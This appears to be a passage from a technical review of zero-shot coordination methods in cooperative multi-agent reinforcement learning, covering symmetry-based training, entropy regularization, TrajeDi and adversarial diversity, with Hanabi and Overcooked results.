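Muglich and colleagues examined one IQL agent's responses to hints over 1,000 games. Before symmetrizing, a hint of one particular colour meant that the partner should discard the first card; afterwards, the responses were more consistent. SAD gains little from symmetrizing, probably because its conventions differ so much between colours that they largely cancel out when averaged. Muglich and colleagues show that averaging many unrelated policies produces close to random play, which is nearly useless even though it is perfectly equivariant.

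### Why equivariance is not enough

The lever game shows the difference between constraining an agent during training and correcting it afterwards. An agent that always picks the same one of the nine levers marked 1 can be symmetrized after training by averaging its policy over all the ways of shuffling those nine. It then picks among them at random, so two such agents match only one time in nine, like unsymmetrized agents from separate runs. Averaging cannot make the agent pick the 0.9 lever, because the original agent never picks it.

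Training under the equivariance constraint finds the 0.9 lever, as Other-Play does, because the agent cannot favour any one of the other nine. Symmetrizing an agent after training removes its preference for one of those nine but does not train it to choose the 0.9 lever.

Training under the constraint can still leave several incompatible solutions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* demonstrates this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, both players choose a lever, gaining a point if they match and losing one if they differ. They see each other's choice after the first round. With nothing to tell the levers apart, both choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either plan treats the levers alike and earns 0.5 points on average, the most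 that Other-Play can achieve. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always differ in the second round after matching in the first, and the average falls to −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this may explain much of plain Other-Play's gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. A gap of about seven points remains after symmetrizing, which is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't prove it, because the symmetrizer used only 10 of the 120 permutations.

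Their remedy is a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains up to 32 Other-Play policies, scores them with the same function and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function is a neural network with random weights that every developer generates from the same seed. Once the labels have been removed from the record of a game, the network turns that record into a number. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method is optimal for the problem as they formalize it. In two toy games, the method came close to the best possible cross-play score.

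Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless reject tie-breaking as an answer to zero-shot coordination. A shared random network is an arbitrary convention that the developers have to agree on beforehand. A natural preference, such as repeating what worked, would be more acceptable, but some games have none. In their second toy game, an extra task makes the two players distinguishable. If the players choose different levers, the best Other-Play policies always make one particular player move to the other's lever, and the choice of player looks arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again, but no tie-breaking rule can select that policy because Other-Play never learns it.

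### Learning a wider set of symmetries

The symmetrizer, like Other-Play, needs someone to supply the symmetries. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, let agents learn them and also widen the definition. An expected return symmetry need not leave the game unchanged. It only has to turn good policies into equally good ones:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{ER}} = \{\phi \in \Psi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^{\alpha}_* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}_*\}.$$

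Here $\Psi$ contains every one-to-one relabelling of the states, actions and observations. $\Pi^{\alpha}_*$ contains the policies with the highest self-play score among those that try every action, with better actions more likely. They must try every action because a policy that never enters some situations would not constrain what a relabelling does there. The new set includes all the ordinary symmetries.

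The wider definition helps in an altered version of the cat-and-dog game, where switching the light on now earns 0.01 points and a correct guess earns 11 for a dog but 10 for a cat. These small differences break the game's symmetries, so Other-Play reduces to self-play, and agents from separate runs still disagree about what the light means. However, swapping the two codes turns one of the best policies into the other. An agent that trains against this swap learns not to trust the light and removes the barrier instead.

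The swap fits the definition only approximately, because it pairs the 0.01 bonus with the other animal, which slightly changes how often the agent should try each action. A later revision of the paper replaces the example with a simpler game that fits the definition exactly.

Finding the symmetries in Hanabi takes several steps.

1. Each developer trains six ordinary self-play policies.
2. A program picks 64 random swaps of two actions.
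3. For each swap, a neural network learns a matching change to the observations. Its reward is the self-play score of the relabelled policies, which stay fixed. Further terms in the objective encourage relabellings that combine well and that undo themselves when applied twice.
4. The developer keeps the eleven relabellings that best preserve the score and trains new agents on them with Other-Play.

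The base method in these experiments is independent PPO, in which each agent updates its own policy with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With Other-Play, all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With Other-Play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Cross-play rises from 8.61 with the true symmetries to 21.64 with the learned ones, which suggests that most of the incompatible conventions had nothing to do with colour names. But 8.61 is far below the Other-Play baselines in earlier papers, and 21.64 is below the cross-play score of Off-Belief Learning at level 4.

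The method did less well in Overcooked V2, a game in which agents prepare meals together. In the one kitchen layout tested, cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8 but self-play scores fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap narrowed mainly because self-play got worse. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the search depends heavily on its starting policies, and that relabelling actions and observations cannot resolve the choice between repeating and switching in the game with two levers.

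### Equivariance through randomness

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, get equivariant agents without using any symmetries in training. (A Dec-POMDP is the formal model of a cooperative game in which each agent sees only part of the situation.) They change one setting of independent PPO, the entropy coefficient, which sets the size of the entropy bonus that rewards an agent for keeping its choice of action random.

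Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has a threshold for the coefficient. Above the threshold, training has exactly one resting point and reaches it from any starting policy. The resting point is a policy that is equivariant under all the game's symmetries, because relabelling a resting point by a symmetry also gives a resting point. Since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

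The theorem has strict conditions:

- The policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every possible history, which is impossible to store for a game like Hanabi.
- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered the noisy steps of real training, but Forkel and colleagues found an error in that part of the proof and now offer it only as a conjecture.
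- The bonus rewards randomness in the current choice only, as PPO's does. A bonus that also rewards reaching situations with more choices can make symmetry breaking worse.

A policy above the threshold may be close to random. Forkel and colleagues therefore make it greedy after training, so that it always takes its most probable action. The greedy version is still equivariant and often scores much higher. The table compares the greedy version with Off-Belief Learning in Hanabi.

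| Method | Two-player self-play | Two-player cross-play | Three-player cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, coefficient 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 3.57 |
| Independent PPO, coefficient 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.28 |
| The same, with the network design of Off-Belief Learning | 24.49 | 24.46 | 24.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, retrained (level 6 for two players, level 4 for three) | 24.35 | 24.30 | 24.47 |
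| Off-Belief Learning, original, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.02 |
| Off-Team Learning, level 5 | not reported | 24.30 | not reported |

With two players, the larger coefficient beats every version of Off-Belief Learning, and Forkel and colleagues report the result as a new record. One two-player run takes a little over 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for level 6 of Off-Belief Learning. Cross-play is now almost equal to self-play in two-player Hanabi, so a better method could improve only slightly on this measure.

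The improvement from 15.45 is less certain than the final score. In a second set of four runs, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 gave an average cross-play score of 22.78, while 0.05 gave 24.48. The setting that controls how far the agent relies on its own predictions of future reward matters as much. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 reduced the cross-play score at the 0.05 coefficient to 16.18. Developers would need to agree on such settings or find good ones by testing agents from their own runs against each other. Their entropy coefficients could differ slightly, because agents with different coefficients played together almost perfectly when both were high and close to each other.

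High entropy does not always lead to a good equivariant policy. In another version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice can give up points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for one point. If she must give up 3 points, she shows him the pet when the entropy coefficient is above a threshold. If she must give up 8, showing the pet is still the best equivariant choice, but above the threshold she ends the game instead, because Bob acts too randomly in training for her to rely on him.

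Forkel and colleagues also give an example similar to the lever game. Matching on either of two equivalent actions scores 3 points, and matching on a third scores 2. With high entropy, the agents choose at random between the first two and average 1.5 points, although both choosing the third would guarantee them 2. The same would happen in the lever game, where agents trained with nearly random partners would prefer the nine equal levers, as level 1 of k-level reasoning does.

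In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores match only when the coefficient is so high that the agents barely learn to play. A moderate increase may still help. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents did better in self-play with a coefficient of 0.05 than with 0.01, for all three network types they tried.

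## Diverse partners: trajectory diversity and adversarial diversity

An agent can also prepare for unfamiliar partners by practising with many different ones. If one partner uses a colour hint to mean "play" and another uses it to mean "discard", the agent must either watch how its partner behaves or rely on grounded information. Diverse partners are also useful for testing, because an agent that plays well with a varied group is more likely to play well with someone new. Trajectory diversity, or TrajeDi (2021), uses diverse partners to train one agent that plays well with all of them. Adversarial diversity (2023) produces partners for testing other agents.

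### How TrajeDi works

TrajeDi trains a population of $n$ partners, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_n$, and one further agent, BR, which learns a common best response to all of them. Only BR plays in the final test. Training minimises the loss

$$-\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)+J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big)+J(\mathrm{BR},\mathrm{BR})+\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected score of a pair, as before. The terms $J(\pi_i,\pi_i)$ reward each partner for playing well with a copy of itself, which keeps the population competent. The terms $J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)$ reward BR and the partners for playing well together, and $J(\mathrm{BR},\mathrm{BR})$ does the same for two copies of BR. The last term is a bonus for diversity among the partners, with weight $\alpha$.

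The bonus generalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much several probability distributions differ. TrajeDi applies it to trajectories, the complete sequences of situations and actions in a game. The divergence is zero if all partners play identically. It reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if no two partners can ever produce the same trajectory. In full,

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}\Big],\qquad \delta_{i,t}(\tau)=\prod_{t'}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}.$$

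Here $\tau$ is a trajectory of $T$ steps, $a_{t'}$ and $s_{t'}$ are the action and situation at step $t'$, and $\bar\delta_t$ is the average of $\delta_{i,t}$ over the partners.

The discount $\gamma$ sets how much of the game each comparison covers. At $\gamma=0$, every exponent is 0 except the one for step $t$, so the formula compares the partners one action at a time. At $\gamma=1$, every exponent is 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence over whole trajectories.

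Suppose two partners play a 60-move game and act identically except for one move. At $\gamma=1$ they already earn the full bonus of $\log 2$, about 0.69, and gain nothing by becoming more different. At $\gamma=0$ they earn a sixtieth of that. Lupu and colleagues included the discount because, in a game with many nearly identical good policies, the partners could otherwise earn the full bonus through trivial differences.

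### The matrix game

Lupu and colleagues first tested TrajeDi in a game with a 10-by-10 grid of payoffs. One player picks a row while the other picks a column, and both earn the number where they cross. The top left corner of the grid looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0.02&0\\0&0&0.02&1&0.02\\0&0&0&0.02&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal pattern continues down to the tenth row and column. Ten cells give a reward of 1, and a team trained in self-play can settle on any of them. But column 1 gives 1 with either of the first two rows, so two players from teams that settled on column 1 always score 1, even if one team chose row 1 and the other chose row 2.

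With two partners, the loss contains five returns and the bonus. The table compares three possible populations, each with its best common response. Each agent can play either role, so "(3,3)" means the agent picks row 3 in one role and column 3 in the other.

| Partners | Partners' self-play | BR with the partners | BR's self-play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at (3,3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| (3,3) and (4,4) | 2 | 1.02 | 1 | 4.02 + α log 2 |
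| (1,1) and (2,1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 + α log 2 |

Partners at (3,3) and (4,4) are as diverse as partners at (1,1) and (2,1), but no single agent can coordinate perfectly with both. Only column 1 allows two different partners to share a perfect teammate. The pair at (1,1) and (2,1) also earns a bonus of $\log 2$, the largest possible for two partners, so this solution has the lowest loss for any positive $\alpha$. Without the bonus, it ties with the other perfect solutions.

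The experiment trained 50 populations of two partners, each population with its own best response. For comparison, it also trained 50 common best responses without the diversity bonus and 50 individual agents. All three groups scored 1 in self-play. In cross-play, the TrajeDi agents also scored 1, while the other two groups did only slightly better than chance. The payoffs of 0.02 help to mislead ordinary learners, because if the column player chooses at random, rows 4 to 9 earn 0.104 on average and rows 1 and 2 earn only 0.1.

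The two comparison groups did not differ significantly in cross-play. Adding more partners evidently doesn't help if they all learn the same convention.

TrajeDi alone does not solve the lever game. With two partners, the returns total 5 if everyone picks the same lever marked 1, and 4.5 if everyone picks the 0.9 lever. If the partners pick different levers marked 1, the total is $4+\alpha\log 2$, which favours neither the 0.9 lever nor any particular lever marked 1. Solving the game requires Other-Play's treatment of symmetries, and Lupu and colleagues expected from the start to combine the two methods in more complex games.

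### TrajeDi in Hanabi

They did so in Hanabi, using pools of Other-Play agents. Lupu and colleagues give these scores on their conference poster:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Single Other-Play agents | 24.24 ± 0.02 | 23.65 ± 0.06 |
| Best response to a pool of Other-Play agents | 24.17 ± 0.04 | 23.66 ± 0.07 |
| The same, with TrajeDi | 24.22 ± 0.01 | 24.09 ± 0.02 |

As in the matrix game, the pool alone does not help. Hu and colleagues had also trained a population of agents in Hanabi while developing Other-Play, but did not get high cross-play scores. With the diversity bonus, the gap between self-play and cross-play shrinks from 0.59 points to 0.13.

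In the abstract of the published paper, Lupu and colleagues also report that TrajeDi beats both baselines in cross-play, although they give no figures there and describe the single agents as trained in self-play. The gain of 0.44 points is well outside the error margins. But the baseline was already 23.65, so the experiment could show only a small improvement, and it tested BR only with agents trained by the same method. It is therefore weak evidence that diverse training helps with other kinds of partner.

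### Trivial differences and sabotage

Lowering $\gamma$ limits the reward for a single odd move, but it does not separate differences that matter from those that don't. Two Hanabi agents may discard different useless cards without affecting the game, and TrajeDi still counts them as diverse. Cui and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial diversity, compare this to a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at different moments instead of learning different ways to walk. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, make the same objection with two cooks who both only carry onions but take different routes through the kitchen.

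An obvious remedy is to require that different agents play badly together. If two agents each do well with copies of themselves but fail as a pair, they presumably follow incompatible conventions. Cui and colleagues tested a simple version called self-play worst response. The agent plays three-quarters of its training games with itself and a quarter with a fixed agent, the repulser, whose style it should avoid. Training reverses the reward in games with the repulser, so the agent gains by scoring badly.

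The agent learned to sabotage the game. It has the same partner throughout each game, so it can tell from the early moves whether that partner is a copy of itself. If not, the agent plays cards that it knows are unplayable. It does this with almost every unfamiliar partner, including those it never met in training. Such agents make poor test partners because no teammate could adapt to them, so a low score doesn't measure the teammate's ability to coordinate.

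Low scores between agents are therefore not enough to establish useful diversity. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, checks whether each of its test partners, which include Hanabi agents, scores higher with its own best response than with those trained for other partners. It also checks whether a neural network can identify a pair from its observations and actions. Most partners pass the first check, though some do well with several best responses, and the network can tell most pairs apart. Neither check is conclusive, since sabotage can produce low scores and a classifier can recognise trivial habits.

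### How adversarial diversity works

Adversarial diversity, which Cui and colleagues call ADVERSITY, builds on Off-Belief Learning. Given a policy called the repulser, it trains an adversary, level by level, that plays well but in a style incompatible with the repulser's.

1. A belief model learns to infer hidden cards from the repulser's games.
2. The adversary plays a game with itself and chooses an action at each turn.
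3. After this choice, the training program randomly decides how to evaluate it. With probability $\lambda$ it uses a repulsive transition, and otherwise an ordinary one.
4. An ordinary transition is the fictitious transition of Off-Belief Learning, with the adversary as its own partner. The rewards count with weight $w=1$.
5. In a repulsive transition, the repulser's belief model draws the cards, as if the repulser had made all earlier moves. The repulser also makes the partner's move. The rewards count with weight $w=-1$.
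6. The adversary learns from the weighted result, and the real game continues with the action it originally chose.

The target for the value of the action is

$$w\,(r_t+\beta r_{t+1})+\beta^2 V,$$

where $r_t$ and $r_{t+1}$ are the rewards from the two fictitious moves and $\beta$ discounts later rewards. $V$ is the estimated value of the position that follows, on the assumption that the same random switch applies at every later turn.

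The adversary cannot tell which partner it faces because its history does not record the switch. It always plays the real game with itself, and the program randomly chooses between the two partners for each evaluation, making a new choice every turn after the adversary has acted. The adversary therefore has to use the same action in both cases. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.25 and that playing a certain card would lower the team's score by $c$ points with either partner. The adversary loses $c$ in three-quarters of the evaluations and gains $c$ in the rest, for an average loss of $c/2$, so it has no incentive to sabotage the game. But it benefits in both cases from a hint that a copy of itself would understand and the repulser would misread.

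The adversary has seven levels. Level 1 starts from the grounded beliefs of ordinary Off-Belief Learning, which discourages arbitrary conventions. $\lambda$ is 0.25 at level 1, then 0.17, 0.09 and 0.01 at levels 2 to 4. From level 5 on, $\lambda$ is zero and training is ordinary Off-Belief Learning. The incompatible style can persist because each level interprets past moves with a belief model trained on the level below.

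### Results of adversarial diversity

Cui and colleagues used four repulsers: Rank Bot, Color Bot, Clone Bot and a level 5 agent from Off-Belief Learning. They trained three adversaries per repulser with each method, using different seeds. All the adversaries scored well in self-play, averaging 23.8 to 23.9 for the simple baseline and 23.9 to 24.2 for adversarial diversity. The table shows how they did when paired with their repulsers and with adversaries from other seeds.

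| Repulser | Baseline with repulser | Baseline between seeds | ADVERSITY with repulser | ADVERSITY between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.94 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 1.36 | 2.98 | 10.93 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 6.22 | 7.48 | 21.38 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 0.00 | 3.39 | 9.07 | 8.33 |

The baseline scores lower with the repulsers, largely because its agents sabotage the game. They knowingly played between 1.14 and 2.36 unplayable cards per game with their repulsers, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 for adversarial diversity. Off-Belief Learning agents make about 0.06 such plays per game even in self-play, so adversarial diversity's rate is close to that of ordinary mistakes and risky bets. The baseline's lowest figure, with Color Bot, is an underestimate. Colour hints seldom prove that a card is unplayable, so the agent plays cards blindly instead, and the count excludes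 those plays. The baseline's agents caused 2.67 of the three lost lives per game, while those of adversarial diversity caused 1.42.

In one of the new styles, Rank Bot's adversaries use colours to point out playable cards. In another, the adversaries of Off-Belief Learning agents discard their last card to tell the partner to play, whereas the agents themselves tend to answer a discard with another discard.

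Cui and colleagues describe the method as reproducible, and the scores support this for Rank Bot and Clone Bot. For the other two repulsers, scores vary widely between seeds, which the average does not show. The three pairs of Color Bot adversaries score 21.15, 8.67 and 2.97, so only two of the three agents found similar conventions. For Off-Belief Learning, the pairs score 13.96, 8.86 and 2.17. One of these adversaries also scores 20.00 with the agent it was supposed to differ from, while the other two score 5.53 and 1.67.

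A likely explanation is that Off-Belief Learning already favours a style based on colours. Color Bot and the Off-Belief Learning agent score 22.52 together, and the adversaries of Rank Bot score about 20 with each of them. Moving away from Rank Bot may therefore lead every seed to this style. If the repulser already plays that way, the adversary has to find a less obvious style, and there may be several that are incompatible with each other.

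This weakens the case for using these adversaries to test zero-shot coordination. Cui and colleagues themselves argue that a method produces poor test partners if its conventions change with small variations in training. The Color Bot and Off-Belief Learning adversaries partly fail that standard, though they do not sabotage games. The published agents can still serve as a fixed test set, but a low score with one of them may mean only that its conventions are arbitrary.

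The method also requires a lot of computation. Each adversary needs seven policies and seven belief models, and training a single policy involves running 6,400 games in parallel. Because their computing power was limited, Cui and colleagues trained the lower four levels first and the upper three afterwards. They identify the amount of computation as the main obstacle to producing a large set of partners by repeatedly training new adversaries against earlier ones.

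### Cheaper and more varied populations

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the resources needed to train a population by letting its members share most of one neural network. Each partner has only a small decision module of its own. When one module chooses an action, a diversity term lowers the value that the others assign to the same action. Without this term, the partners soon all chose the same actions.

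In two-player Hanabi with five partners, the method scored 20.77 in cross-play, compared with 15.95 for a version of TrajeDi built on the same shared network. That version is much weaker than the one on the poster, which scored 24.09 with a pool of Other-Play agents. Off-Belief Learning scored 23.80 in the same test, but only 3.80 with 40 agents trained by self-play methods. With those 40 agents, the method scored 15.95 and TrajeDi scored 14.13, and the difference between these two scores is within the error margins.

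Larger populations helped only up to a point. In five-player Hanabi, the new method's score with self-play agents rose from 6.18 with a population of two partners to 11.35 with five, barely changed with eight, and fell to 9.10 with fifteen.

Other methods train incompatible partners with less computation and less sabotage. CoMeDi, a 2023 method, starts some training games with an unfamiliar partner, then replaces that partner with a copy of the agent at a random moment. As in adversarial diversity, this discourages sabotage because the agent may soon have to score points from the same position. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, get a similar effect by simulating games between copies of the agent from positions it reached with other partners.

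They tested this in a simple task where two agents have to meet at one of four points, and either can sabotage the attempt by leaving the area. Agents trained by LIPO, a method similar to Cui and colleagues' baseline, did this in 59% of games with other partners, compared with 9% for CoMeDi and 1.1% for the new method. In the cooking game Overcooked, Loo and colleagues replaced the exact simulator with a learned model. Training eight partners then took at most a third as many steps in the real game as CoMeDi. Agents trained with these partners did about as well with 40 human players as agents trained with the older populations, so the main gain was in efficiency.

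TrajeDi's partners all learn from the same reward, but developers may train agents for the same goal with different intermediate rewards. In Overcooked, for example, one developer might reward a cook for picking up dishes and another for putting ingredients in a pot. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) trained a TrajeDi population for each of ten such reward schemes and had the ten resulting best responses vote on every action.

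With partners trained on unknown reward schemes, the two best methods for choosing the ten schemes scored 62.2% to 119.2% higher than a vote among ten TrajeDi agents all trained on the same scheme. Voting alone also helped a lot. In one kitchen, it raised ordinary TrajeDi's score from 20.6 to 67.4, and varying the rewards as well raised it to 131.4.

Teiletche and colleagues vary the partners' roles directly. They have a language model describe different ways to play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, and write a program for each. They trained an agent with these programs and tested it with hand-written partners in four games. The agent had the highest average score in all four, but its error bars overlapped with CoMeDi's in two of them, including Overcooked.

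In Overcooked, training with a narrow population limited what an agent learned. Most partners trained in self-play fetched onions, so an agent trained with them never learned to do that job and put no onions in the pot during the tests. The agent trained with the written programs shared all the main tasks with its partners, but its score with its worst partner varied greatly across five runs, with a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 44.6.
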